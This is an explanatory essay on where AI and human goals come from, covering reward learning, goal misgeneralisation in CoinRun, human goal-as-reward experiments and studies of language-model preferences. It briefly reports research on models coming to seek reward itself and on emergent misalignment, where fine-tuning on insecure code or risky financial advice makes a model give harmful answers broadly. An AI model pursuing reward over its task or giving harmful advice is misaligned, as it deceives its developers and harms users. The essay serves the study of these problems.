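Observing new levels may help an agent even without new rewards. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent learned the correct goal after it kept learning, without any reward information, in levels where the coin was no longer at the end. An agent can learn from such levels that the coin and the end of the level are different things, but not which of the two earned the reward in training. The method therefore needs another way to determine that.

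Like rewards, labels can fit more than one rule. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), who work at OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, mention a program trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays that instead learned to recognise which hospital took the picture. The labels were correct, but sorting the X-rays by hospital and sorting them by signs of disease both matched the labels. A label gives the learner more information than a reward does about a given example, but neither determines what the learner should do when two features that always occurred together in training no longer do.

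### Does a trained agent want its reward?

Besides the coin or the end of the level, the CoinRun agent could have learned to pursue the reward itself. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that we should not expect trained agents to do this. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. In his example, such an agent would rather receive a reward without eating pizza than eat pizza without a reward.

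The robot's float allows a similar test. The robot could use its hand to push down the float in an empty cup and earn a reward without any water, or it could fill a cup that has no float and earn nothing. A robot that wants the reward itself would push the float, and a robot that wants a full cup would fill the other cup.

Turner's argument depends on how training works. His essay is about policy gradient methods that do not use a model of the world, a family that includes the method Langosco and colleagues used. In a simple version, the robot gives each action a score θ and chooses it with a probability π proportional to exp(θ). If the chosen action earns a reward r and the average reward is b, the score of that action changes by

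α(r − b)(1 − π),

and the score of every other action changes by −α(r − b)π, where π is that action's own probability. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of one third for each action, fills the cup and receives 1. With α at 1 and an average reward of one third, the score for filling the cup rises by 0.44 and the other two fall by 0.22. The robot will now fill the cup with a probability of 0.49.

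The reward has changed what the robot tends to do, but the robot doesn't have to represent the reward. Turner concludes that reward is best understood as shaping an agent's thinking, not as expressing how good an outcome is. This conflicts with Rolf and Asada's claim that reward expresses value in its most primitive form. On Turner's view, a reward of 1 for a full cup makes the robot more likely to repeat whatever it just did. If the robot had happened to push the float down, the reward would have strengthened that habit instead.

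The difference matters most once training has ended. If an engineer then moves the wire from the cup to the lamp, the robot will go on filling the cup, because its rewards no longer change its behaviour. *two notions of a goal*, an essay that distinguishes the states an agent aims at from the measure of its success, points out that people and animals, by contrast, keep learning while they act. Rolf and Asada's claim that further rewards can correct a wrong goal applies only while an agent is still learning.

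Turner's argument also does not cover agents that use a reward function to make decisions, such as LeCun's proposed machine and, apparently, the rats that approached the salt lever. A built-in rule for rating outcomes directly influences what these agents choose, so it does express value for them.

Even with the methods Turner discusses, an agent could come to want its reward. In the robot's training, "make the float rise" earned exactly as much reward as "fill the cup", just as reaching the end of the level earned as much as getting the coin, so the way training works does not rule out either goal. Turner is right that training on reward does not automatically make an agent want it, but his prediction that agents will not come to value reward above all else needs further evidence about which goals are easier to learn.

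Researchers have begun to look for that evidence. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* says there are early signs of motivations resembling a desire for reward in AI systems, but that several closely related motivations are at least about as plausible. Højmark and colleagues have developed a method for measuring how strongly a model seeks reward. This is harder than moving a coin, because a system that wants to do its task well and one that wants only the reward behave the same way whenever good work earns the reward. A system's stated reasons may not settle the matter either. If it writes that a certain answer would get a higher reward, it may want the reward for its own sake or be using it as a clue to what its user wants.

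## Can an agent choose a goal first and find it rewarding afterwards?

In Rolf and Asada's account, the robot wants a full cup because full cups have earned it rewards. People often seem to choose a goal first and find it rewarding afterwards. Someone who decides to finish a crossword is pleased to fill in the last square, even though that square has never brought her food, money or praise. She would not have cared about that square if she had picked a different puzzle.

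Some psychologists think that goals define rewards. In their review of goals and learning, Molinaro and Collins define a reward as a signal of how well an agent is doing with respect to its current goal. They illustrate this with Roald Dahl's novel *Matilda*, in which a boy enjoys a stolen piece of chocolate cake, then feels sick when his headmistress makes him eat a whole one in front of the school. When the other children start to cheer, he finishes it with new energy. He is eating the same kind of cake throughout, but the cheering gives him a reason to want to finish it.

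The two accounts make different predictions about the robot. If its rewards come only from the float in the cup, overwriting its goal with "lamp on" changes its behaviour only for a while. If it instead gives itself a reward of 1 whenever the outcome matches its current goal, the new goal also changes what it finds rewarding, and it will keep lighting the lamp. Researchers have tried something similar with people in several experiments, giving them an arbitrary goal and testing whether they can learn from reaching it.

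### Making a picture rewarding

McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2021), in *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, scanned people's brains while they learned by trial and error which choices led to good outcomes. Sometimes the good outcome was a point, and sometimes it was an abstract pattern, new to the participants, that the experimenters had just told them to aim for. People learned from these patterns, and the patterns produced signals in the brain's dopamine circuits much like those that follow familiar rewards. The prefrontal cortex, which helps people keep plans in mind, seemed to help shape these signals.

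Molinaro and Collins, in *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems for goal achievement*, repeated the behavioural part of this study with a simpler task. Participants had to learn which of three keys went with each of six pictures, so someone guessing would be right about 33 percent of the time. In some blocks, a correct answer earned "+1" and a wrong one "+0". In the other blocks, participants first saw two abstract patterns labelled "Goal" and "Nongoal", and a correct answer produced the goal pattern.

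| Goal and nongoal patterns | Correct answers with points | Correct answers with patterns |
|---|---|---|
| New on every trial | 79% | 65% |
| The same throughout | 79% | 76% |

The second experiment had 93 participants. The paper gives 90 for the first, although its statistical tests correspond to 82.

The first row matters more for the order of goals and rewards. A model-free learner moves its value for each key towards the reward r it receives. If r came from past experience with the pattern, it would be 0 on every trial, because each pattern was new. The learner would never find out which keys were correct and would stay near 33 percent. To reach 65 percent, people must have worked out r by comparing the pattern they saw with the one they were aiming for.

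Participants still learned less well with patterns than with points. Forgetting which pattern was the goal does not seem to explain this. Participants rarely made mistakes when Molinaro and Collins asked them to press another key to "collect" each good outcome, and those who had more trouble collecting patterns than points did not have noticeably more trouble learning from them. Keeping a new goal in mind probably took up some of the memory people needed to learn the keys, since the gap shrank from 14 percentage points to 3 when the patterns stayed the same. Participants also said that patterns felt less rewarding than points.

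### Turning a goal into a rule

Molinaro and Collins (2026), in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, suggest that keeping the same goal helps because people gradually replace it with a simple rule for recognising success. At first, people hold the whole goal in working memory, which keeps a small amount of information available for immediate use. With practice, they pick out the few features that matter, such as "anything purple", and move this rule to long-term memory. They can then recognise success automatically, leaving working memory free for the rest of the task. A chess beginner might similarly start by aiming for a particular position and end up with a general rule to control the centre of the board.

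In the first experiment, 54 students learned six pictures in each block, with one, two, three or four different pairs of goal and nongoal patterns. They learned less well as the number of pairs rose, even though each trial displayed its own goal at the start, so they never needed to remember the other pairs. Even with a single pair, they did worse than with points, by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points.

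These results could also mean that similar patterns interfered with each other in memory. The second experiment, with 51 students, therefore kept the number of patterns the same and changed only how easily a rule could summarise them. Each block used eight figures that differed in shape, colour and whether they were filled in. In the easy blocks, one feature separated the goals from the nongoals. For example, all the filled figures might be goals. In the hard blocks, the goals might be a filled orange diamond, a filled green circle, an empty green diamond and an empty orange circle.

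No short rule identifies the goals in the second list. Only half of the filled figures are goals, as are half of the orange figures and half of the diamonds. Even two features are not enough, because a filled orange figure is a goal if it is a diamond and a non-goal if it is a circle. Participants therefore had to use all three features, and they learned the keys less well, by between 3 and 13 percentage points. They also made more mistakes in recognising goals in the hard blocks, but these mistakes did not account for the whole difference in learning.

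Participants collected goal figures faster with practice, averaging 422 milliseconds in the first set of blocks and 316 in the second. They sped up more in the easy blocks. People whose collection slowed less when they went from points to patterns also lost less accuracy, which fits the idea that an automatic rule frees memory for learning. But Molinaro and Collins point out that better learning could instead cause faster collection, because someone who has learned the right keys expects a success and can react to it sooner.

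Four further experiments tested other explanations. Showing the same goals more often did not help when there were too many to remember, so repetition alone is not enough. Learning suffered when a pattern was a goal on some trials and a nongoal on others, even when the number of patterns and their frequency stayed the same. This suggests that people build up a rule from the goals they have had so far, rather than starting afresh on every trial.

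Such a rule closely resembles Rolf and Asada's set of equivalent states. A student who treats every filled figure as a success ignores shape and colour, just as the robot ignores the direction of the cup's handle. The rule could also be wrong in the same way as the robot's rule that only red cups count. Molinaro and Collins suggest testing whether simplified rules lead people to misjudge new outcomes. They also connect their results with value capture, the philosophers' term for replacing rich values with simple measures.

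### Wanting the best option

People also seem to add goals of their own to the rewards an experimenter gives them. Someone who enjoys chocolate ice cream may be less pleased with it after noticing that the shop also had pistachio, which she likes more. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, propose that her satisfaction combines two signals:

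total reward = ω × goal signal + (1 − ω) × outside reward.

The goal signal is 1 if she got the best option available and 0 otherwise, and ω is the weight she gives it.

They tested this idea on data from 800 participants in an earlier experiment by Bavard and colleagues. In the first phase, participants learned to choose between the two symbols in each pair. In one pair, the worse symbol gave 10 points a quarter of the time. In another, the better symbol gave 1 point three quarters of the time. When these two symbols later appeared together, the 10-point symbol was worth 2.5 points on average and the 1-point symbol 0.75, but participants chose the 10-point symbol just 42 percent of the time.

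Suppose both signals run from 0 to 1, so that 10 points count as 1 and 1 point as 0.1, and people count each win as reaching their goal. The symbol that pays 10 points then has an average total reward of 0.25 whatever ω is. The symbol that pays 1 point has an average of 0.75ω + 0.075(1 − ω), which is greater than 0.25 when ω is above about 0.26. With ω at 0.56, the average that Molinaro and Collins estimated, it is 0.45. The symbol that pays fewer points seems better because choosing it had led to success more often.

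An older theory, range adaptation, explains the same choices without goals. It assumes that people rescale each reward according to the lowest and highest ones available:

(reward − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

A win of 10 and a win of 1 both become 1, so the symbol that wins more often seems better. The two theories differ when there are three options. If the options pay 14, 50 and 86 points, range adaptation gives the middle one a value of 0.5, whereas the goal signal gives it 0 because it is not the best. Molinaro and Collins ran a new experiment with options like these, then repeated it, and found that the model with a goal signal described people's behaviour better. Among the 800 participants, that model best described about 34 percent, compared with 19 percent for range adaptation, so people may not all value options in the same way.

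This is evidence that people find it rewarding to reach a goal they were not explicitly given. But their goal was to get the best option, and an option was best because it gave more points. The goal therefore depended on an earlier ranking by reward, unlike the goal of producing an arbitrary pattern.

### Goals that contain their own reward

People also invent goals whose rewards nobody has specified. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2025), Davidson, Todd and colleagues asked people to make up single-player games in a simulated room, then wrote each game as a short program that computes a score from a record of what the player did. For example, the robot could invent a game that gives one point for each cup it fills while the lamp is on and subtracts one for each spill. If it fills one cup in the dark and two with the lamp on, and spills once, it scores 2 − 1 = 1.

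A program of this kind can express conditions that a single target state cannot, such as doing things in a certain order. It also calculates the score, so anyone who adopts the goal immediately has a reward function. Davidson and colleagues then trained a model to recognise what made a program resemble the games people had invented, and used it to produce new games. When these were of the same general kinds as people's own games, human judges could not tell the two apart.

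The model had learned from examples what human games are like, but this did not motivate it to play them. A player could use the same program to get the highest score or the lowest. The program defines success only for someone who has already decided to play.

*Goals and the Structure of Experience* goes further and argues that a goal determines how an agent describes the world as well as what it values. Reinforcement learning usually assumes that an agent describes its situation first and then attaches rewards to that description. The 2025 paper draws instead on Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that we group things under one concept because they serve the same purpose. For example, objects of many shapes are all cups to someone who wants to drink.

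The paper calls these groups telic states, after the Greek word for an end or purpose. For someone who only wants to reach the park, every route there belongs to the same telic state. If she also wants coffee on the way, the routes split into two telic states, depending on whether they pass the café. A robot that cares only about the cup has no reason to distinguish the lit lamp from the shut door, since neither is a full cup.

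To learn, the agent reduces the distance between its behaviour and the telic state it wants. Suppose the robot's usual policy fills the cup 30 percent of the time, and it wants to do so 80 percent of the time. The distance, measured in the same way as risk in active inference, is

0.8 ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.7) = 0.53.

The robot can change its policy to reduce this distance without first receiving a separate reward.

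However, a robot that prefers empty cups would also need to distinguish full cups from everything else. It would group its possible policies the same way, by how often they fill the cup, but rank the groups in the opposite order. So the description shows what an agent cares about but not which outcome it prefers. Description and valuation may arise together from a goal, as the paper proposes, but the goal already contains the preference.

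### What the participants already wanted

A defender of Rolf and Asada can answer that the participants in these experiments had reasons to adopt the goals they were given. Besides the wish for approval, Rigoli mentions that people doing laboratory tasks may want to feel capable, avoid boredom or be cooperative. Molinaro and Collins's participants were students who received course credit, and teachers had probably praised them for years for doing what they were asked.

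On this view, the abstract pattern is a means to something the student already wanted. The robot could behave similarly if its designer had rewarded it for obeying. If it were told to light the lamp, it would treat the lit lamp as a success, even though it had never received a reward from the lamp before. Rolf and Crook allow for this by including obedience among the things a robot might value.

The experiments rule out only some versions of this reply. The patterns that changed on every trial could not have become valuable through earlier pairings with food, money or praise, so a value stored for each outcome cannot explain how people learned from them. But the students could already have found it rewarding to do as they were told, or to succeed at whatever they attempted. Rigoli notes that psychologists have proposed that humans have an innate need for competence. A person with that need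 would find it rewarding to reach almost any goal, including an arbitrary one.

One way to test this would be to remove the general motive. The researchers could end the experiment, tell the students that nobody would see their results, and then let them press a key that produced the old goal pattern. If they kept pressing it, the pattern would have become valuable for its own sake, like the cue that rats in Parkinson's experiment worked for after the sugar water had lost its appeal. When the goal pattern stayed the same throughout the task, students started with no preference but gradually came to like it more than the nongoal pattern, which is weak evidence for such a change. Molinaro and Collins also call for studies of goals that people set themselves, where obedience is a less likely explanation.

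Suppose the reply is right and people have a built-in reward for reaching whatever goal they currently hold. Reward then comes first in one sense, because without this rule no goal would matter to them. But the rule is the same whether the goal involves patterns, crosswords or cups. It gives a reward of 1 for lighting the lamp if that is the goal, and the same reward for turning it off if that is the goal instead. So it can explain why people pursue their goals, but not why they choose them.

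### Choosing among goals

Molinaro and Collins suggest treating the choice of a goal like any other choice, in which a person estimates the value of each option and then uses some rule to pick one. Someone may want to become a doctor because she predicts, from what she knows about the world, that she will earn a good salary. She may also take the fact that her mother is a doctor as a sign that the goal is worthwhile and achievable, which saves her from working out its value herself. Or she may enjoy getting better at biology.

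People also tend to return to tasks at which they have succeeded. If reaching a goal is rewarding, and the reward makes the person more likely to choose that goal again, a passing interest can turn into a habit. Molinaro and Collins suggest that addiction may involve an extreme case of this process, in which a drug boosts the reward and the person keeps choosing goals that lead to the drug.

Goals and rewards still depend on each other, a circularity that Molinaro and Collins acknowledge and *Goals and the Structure of Experience* calls vicious. A higher-level preference for choosing between goals does not remove the problem, since we would then need to explain that preference.

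A partial answer is that people value different things before and after they choose a goal. According to *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014), a person selecting a goal carefully weighs the costs and benefits of each option, but once engaged in the goal, mainly values progress towards it. A hiker might choose a mountain for its view and fresh air, then judge each step by whether it brings her closer to the top. The values she uses to choose the mountain need not come from the goal of climbing it.

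Some evidence suggests that people do change in this way. In one experiment described by Molinaro and Collins, participants planned a route to one of two equally distant targets on a grid. A disruption then moved them closer to the other target. Most kept going to the target they had chosen, even though switching would have been faster. A two-stage theory explains their persistence, but not where the values in the first stage come from. Some may come from bodily needs or other inherited rewards, which would return us to Rolf and Asada's account.

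*Goals and the Structure of Experience* proposes choosing goals by a property that would be useful whatever the agent wanted. It calls a goal telic-controllable if the agent can reach all of the goal's telic states through limited changes to its policy. Suppose the robot can change its policy by at most 0.2 at a time, on the same measure of distance as before. Going from filling the cup 30 percent of the time to 80 percent is a change of 0.53, which is too large. But the robot can first aim for 60 percent, a change of 0.19, and then for 80 percent, a change of 0.09. Similarly, a chess player at the start of a game does better to aim for control of the centre than for checkmate, which is too far off to plan.

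This is a good way to divide a difficult goal into manageable ones, but it starts from a goal the agent already has. It also rates a goal and its opposite as equally controllable, because the robot whose goal is empty cups has the same telic states as the robot whose goal is full ones.

### Learning progress

Robots that choose their own goals often use another criterion, learning progress, which measures how fast the robot is getting better at reaching each goal. In its simplest form,

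learning progress = recent success rate − earlier success rate.

Suppose the robot has tried three goals several times.

| Goal | Earlier success rate | Recent success rate | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pour without spilling | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Light the lamp | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Make the sun shine | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A robot that always picks the goal with the highest progress will practise pouring. If it chooses each goal with a probability proportional to its progress on that goal, it will spend about 94 percent of its attempts on pouring, 6 percent on the lamp and none on the weather. Once it pours well, its progress on pouring will fall towards 0 and it will move on to other goals. The robot does not need a designer to say which goals are too easy or impossible, because its success rate on both kinds barely changes.

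The rule resembles the learning-progress version of curiosity, but measures improvement in reaching goals instead of in prediction. It differs from a reward for success, which would favour the lamp, and from a reward for difficulty, which would favour the weather.

Baranes and Oudeyer used this idea in SAGG-RIAC, a system described in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots* (2013). The robot divides the space of possible goals, such as all the places its hand might go, into regions. It tracks how quickly it is improving in each region and sets itself more goals where it is improving fastest. They tested the system on an arm with many joints, a four-legged robot learning to walk in any direction, and an arm learning to control a fishing rod with a flexible line. The robots learned more efficiently when they chose goals by progress than when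 they chose them at random. They moved gradually from easier to harder goals and discovered which ones they could not reach.

Part of the advantage comes from having goals at all. As with goal babbling, a robot that picks places to reach needs only one good movement for each, whereas random movements often lead to the same place. Later researchers developed this approach into a family of methods called goal exploration processes, in which the robot sets a goal, adapts the movement that previously came closest to it, and remembers the result even if it misses. For example, a robot that fails to put the cup on the shelf may still learn how to put it on the floor.

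People also seem to take learning progress into account. In studies that Molinaro and Collins review, people who could choose between tasks based their choices on both their sense of progress and their current performance. They avoided tasks that were too simple or impossible and moved on to harder ones as they improved.

These robots choose from a space of goals that a designer has laid out. Researchers use the term "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "goal", for agents that represent and generate their own goals. Language models make it easier to build such agents because the models can describe a new goal in words or write it as a program.

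In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues trained a language model to set itself programming and reasoning tasks and then solve them. A separate program ran the code to check the answers. The model received one reward for solving tasks and another for proposing useful ones. The reward for proposing a task was the share of the model's attempts at it that failed, or 0 if they all failed. A task the model solved once in four attempts earned 0.75, one it solved three times in four earned 0.25, and one it always or never solved earned nothing.

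This reward measures how hard a task is now, not whether the model is getting better at it. If the model could propose guessing the result of a coin toss, it would be right half the time and keep receiving a reward of about 0.5 for proposing the task, without learning anything. A reward based on learning progress would be 0 for this task. Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem by accepting only programs that always give the same output for the same input.

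With thousands of possible goals, an agent cannot try each one often enough to measure its progress. In *MAGELLAN* (2025) by Gaven, Carta and colleagues, an agent built on a language model learns to predict its progress instead. It uses similarities between goals described in words, so improving at one goal can change its estimate for a related goal it has hardly tried. In their experiments, MAGELLAN was the only method compared that mastered all of a large, changing set of goals.

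Learning progress ranks goals by how much an agent would gain from practising them, not by how good it would be to reach them. If the robot's success rose from 0.2 to 0.5 both at pouring water into the cup and at pouring it onto the owner's books, both goals would score 0.3. The score also falls as the robot masters a goal. Once it can fill the cup every time, it has nothing left to learn from doing so, and would choose to practise something else even when its owner is thirsty.

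## Where do the goals of language models come from?

Language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, often answer as if they preferred some states of the world to others. For example, a model has never been thirsty, but it will suggest a glass of water for a thirsty guest. Developers train these models in stages that together use all three of the signals Rolf and Asada compared, so we can ask which signal these apparent preferences come from, although the stages are hard to separate.

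### The stages of training

In pretraining, the model reads a large amount of text, split into words or pieces of words called tokens, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Its loss is −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that came next. For example, if a story says "She was thirsty, so she filled the cup" and the model gave "cup" a probability of 0.5, its loss on that word is 0.69. If it gave 0.8, its loss is 0.22. The robot that learned how often the lamp, the cup and the door occurred was trained with the same loss function. Nobody has to label the text, so pretraining looks like unsupervised learning.

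But the robot observed a room, whereas text records what people did. The word "cup" is both the next piece of the input and a word that a writer chose. A model that learns to predict the word is copying the writer's action, so pretraining is a kind of behavioural cloning, which is supervised learning. Rolf and Asada's argument by elimination assumes that the kinds of signal do not overlap, but pretraining is both unsupervised and supervised.

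Developers use less text in the later stages but choose it more carefully. The table includes two common methods for training models on judgements of answers, direct preference optimization (DPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

| Stage | What the model receives | What training does |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Text that people wrote | Makes each next token more probable |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers that developers selected | Makes each token of those answers more probable |
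| DPO | Pairs of a better and a worse answer | Makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one |
| GRPO | A reward for each of several answers the model wrote | Makes answers with above-average rewards more probable |

Supervised fine-tuning usually keeps the pretraining loss, −ln q, and changes only the training text. Suppose 70 percent of the writers in the pretraining text want a cup full and 30 percent want it empty. The model's average loss is lowest, at 0.61, when it predicts the two wishes in those proportions, so it learns both without adopting either. If developers then train it only on examples in which someone fills the cup, it will write about full cups nearly every time, a preference that comes from the developers' choice of examples.

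The reward in GRPO can come from a program that checks answers to mathematical problems, or from a reward model, a second network that learns to score answers from people's comparisons. For each comparison, the reward model's loss is

−ln σ(r(better) − r(worse)),

where r is the score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). If both answers get the same score, the loss is 0.69, and if the better one scores 2 points more, it is 0.13.

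### Is predicting text a goal?

In Patel's 2025 interview, Sutton claimed that large language models have no goals. Patel replied that their goal is to predict the next token. Sutton answered that this is not a goal because it does not change the world, since the tokens arrive whatever the model predicts. He also argued that without a goal there is no right thing to say, so a language model has no ground truth against which to check what it says. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the right action is the one that brings reward.

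Rolf and Asada's definition supports Sutton's first step. It requires an agent to bring about a goal by its own action, but the next word of a printed story stays the same whatever the model predicts. The definition also excludes open-ended improvement, and reducing a loss is a form of open-ended improvement.

The training objective is not a goal of the model, but the trained model could still have goals. Similarly, natural selection favoured rats that left more descendants, but rats want salt. We also have to distinguish the model's goals from those of the people it imitates. For example, pretraining teaches the model to predict the words of a crime novel. The novel describes what a murderer and a detective want, and its author wanted something else, perhaps to entertain. We have to test the model to find out what it tends to do when someone asks it for advice.

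Once people use the model, its tokens also affect the world, because people read them or computers run them as code. Sutton described the next token as the model's action, so his remark that predictions influence nothing applies only to training.

Patel objected to the second step, pointing out that a model in training predicts what comes next and learns from its errors. This does give it a ground truth for its predictions, but Sutton is right that this ground truth doesn't determine what is good to say. If an old book says that the sun goes round the earth, "earth" is the correct prediction, although it would be the wrong thing to tell a pupil.

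Sutton accepts that predictions about the world have a ground truth even without reward, because one can see what happens. He objects that a language model predicts what a person would say, not what will happen in response. However, its training text includes many conversations, where the next words are often somebody's response.

Patel also argued that imitation gives a model a useful starting point, because it then gets some answers right and can learn from rewards. Sutton rejected this, arguing that nothing can count as knowledge until there is a definition of what is right. But the definition can come later, since the robot that recorded where its policies led could use those records for any reward it was given afterwards.

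How much a model learns from reward can depend heavily on how often it already succeeds. Suppose GRPO samples eight answers to a problem and rewards only correct ones. If all eight fail, no answer is above average and the model learns nothing. A model that solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 0.8 percent chance of at least one success among the eight answers, while a model that solves it once in four has a 90 percent chance.

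Patel's last example was a model that had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He said it therefore had the goal of getting problems right. Sutton agreed that such a model can have the goal of finding a proof, and said it is in some way given this goal. He thinks mathematics is a special case, because a model can compute the consequences of a mathematical step but has to learn the consequences of acting in the physical world. Finding a proof fits Rolf and Asada's definition well, since any valid proof is enough and the search ends when the model has one. Given Sutton's concession, his original claim covers, at most, models that have not had this kind of training.

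In his reflections on the interview, transcribed in StationLM's *Dwarkesh Podcast*, Patel argued that imitation is simply reinforcement learning with episodes one token long. The comparison is loose. If 70 percent of writers want full cups and 30 percent want empty ones, a model that gets a reward of 1 for each match with a writer does best by always choosing full cups, for an average reward of 0.7. Pretraining instead teaches the model to copy the proportions, which would give an average reward of only 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Another difference is that a label identifies the right token even if the model would never have tried it.

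Sutton's emphasis had changed by 2026. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast with Sutton and his former student, he still called having a goal a central part of the mind, but he did not repeat his argument that language models lack one. His main objection was that their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, never change once the models are in use. He called the models an amazing breakthrough in the use of language, which he thinks makes up perhaps a quarter of intelligence. He was also more open to prior knowledge, saying that it need not, in principle, conflict with learning.

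The objection about weights is more about learning than about goals. A model with fixed weights could still have a goal, like the robot that keeps filling cups after its training has ended, but it couldn't correct that goal if it were wrong.

### Do trained models have preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for preferences in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 percent fall in global poverty, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer. They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the answers. In their formula, the utility of an outcome x varies between answers around an average μ(x), with a variance of σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

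P = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a full cup averages 1, a lit lamp averages 0 and both have a variance of 1, a model chooses the cup 76 percent of the time.

This kind of formula fitted the preferences of larger models better. The largest models had circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, in fewer than 1 percent of the sampled triples. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time. Some preferences were probably not what any developer intended. For example, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American ones.

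Larger models also had more similar preferences, and Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this is because they were pretrained on overlapping text. But the models they list for most experiments are all chat models, which had already been through later stages of training. Without results from the corresponding base models, which have only been pretrained, we can't tell which stage produced the preferences.

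Mazeika and colleagues showed that labels can change a language model's goals. They had a language model play the members of a citizens' assembly, with profiles based on US census data, and fine-tuned a smaller chat model on the assembly's choices. On questions not used in training, the smaller model's agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent.

### How stable are these preferences?

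The preferences in *Utility Engineering* persisted through translation, spelling mistakes and long passages of unrelated computer code, but none of these changes gives the model a different task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) collected over 1.2 million choices that five models made while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also without any such task.

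The models ranked 50 outcomes in broadly the same order across tasks, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. A change of that size would turn a rate of ten lives for one into about four for one or 25 for one. Rewording the questions had much less effect. These results would roughly fit the idea that pretraining taught the models the preferences of many kinds of writer and the task indicated which kind to imitate, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

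Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether preferences extend to new cases. They took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering*, wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best, and compared every version with the same 30 alternatives. A model that prefers an outcome to some alternative should also prefer a better version of that outcome to the same alternative. The table shows how often three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed the test, meaning that they never became less likely to choose the outcome as it improved.

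| Model | Without reasoning first | With reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41% | 59% |

The test is strict because one small dip among the seven versions counts as a failure. Even so, the largest model did not do best, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that preferences become more coherent as models grow. Letting the models reason helped more than making them larger.

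A model's ranking of outcomes may also fail to motivate its behavior. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) worked out how seven models ranked outcomes, and these rankings predicted 94.4 percent of further choices. They then asked the models to write competition entries in the form of essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the entries without being told what was at stake.

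| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong request for effort against ordinary request | 76.8% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The models wrote no better for outcomes they preferred, although they could have, since a request for effort improved their work. The stakes did have some effect, because the models did worse work when winning would fund something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so this aversion may come from later training.

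Abel and Ho hold that a goal must control behaviour, and by that standard most of these rankings are not goals. But the result covers only writing quality. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose actions with uncertain outcomes. The preferences it inferred from those choices described the models' later actions much better than their stated preferences did. Language models may therefore have preferences that guide their actions in a particular task, even if asking them to rank kayaks and poverty rates does not reveal those preferences.

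Reward models offer a better way to check what pretraining contributes, because researchers can build them from different base models and train them on the same comparisons. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examined how they weigh agency, which includes values such as achievement, against communion, which includes caring for others. Reward models built from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama weighed the two differently, and the gap remained after their rankings settled about a third of the way through training. Training on more comparisons narrowed the gap, but it was still striking in some reward models after more than 630,000 comparisons. Pretraining can thus have a lasting effect on how a model values things. But a reward model only scores answers, so this doesn't show that a base model pursues anything.

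### Narrow examples and broad changes

Supervised fine-tuning can change a model's behavior well beyond what its examples cover. Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security flaws, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduced the effect by fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model, on risky financial advice. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7 percent, and the model's score on an honesty test fell from 56.3 to 46.2 percent.

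The examples fit more than one goal. They are consistent with both "give risky financial advice" and "give people harmful advice", just as both "get the coin" and "reach the end of the level" earned the reward in CoinRun. The financial examples contain no information about how to answer questions on other subjects, so whatever made the change spread must already have been in the model. Perhaps pretraining text links risky financial advice with other harmful advice, because people who give reckless advice about money often give bad advice about other things.

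The 2026 steering experiments support the idea that fine-tuning draws on what a model has already learned. They took a pattern of internal activity associated with honesty from the model before its financial training and added it to the model afterwards. Honesty rose above its original level, to between 74.6 and 79.4 percent, and the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half, to between 20.8 and 24.2 percent. The training had evidently not erased the model's representation of honesty.

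*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. This worked with both base and chat models, so some of the relevant differences between questions are already present after pretraining.

These tests measure models' outputs, and a model that recommends something harmful does not necessarily have harm as a goal. But the tests show that training on labels can give a model a broader tendency than the labels specify. If the rest of that tendency comes from pretraining, then what the model learns from supervised examples in these cases depends on patterns in the text it was trained on earlier.

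### The same opinions through different signals

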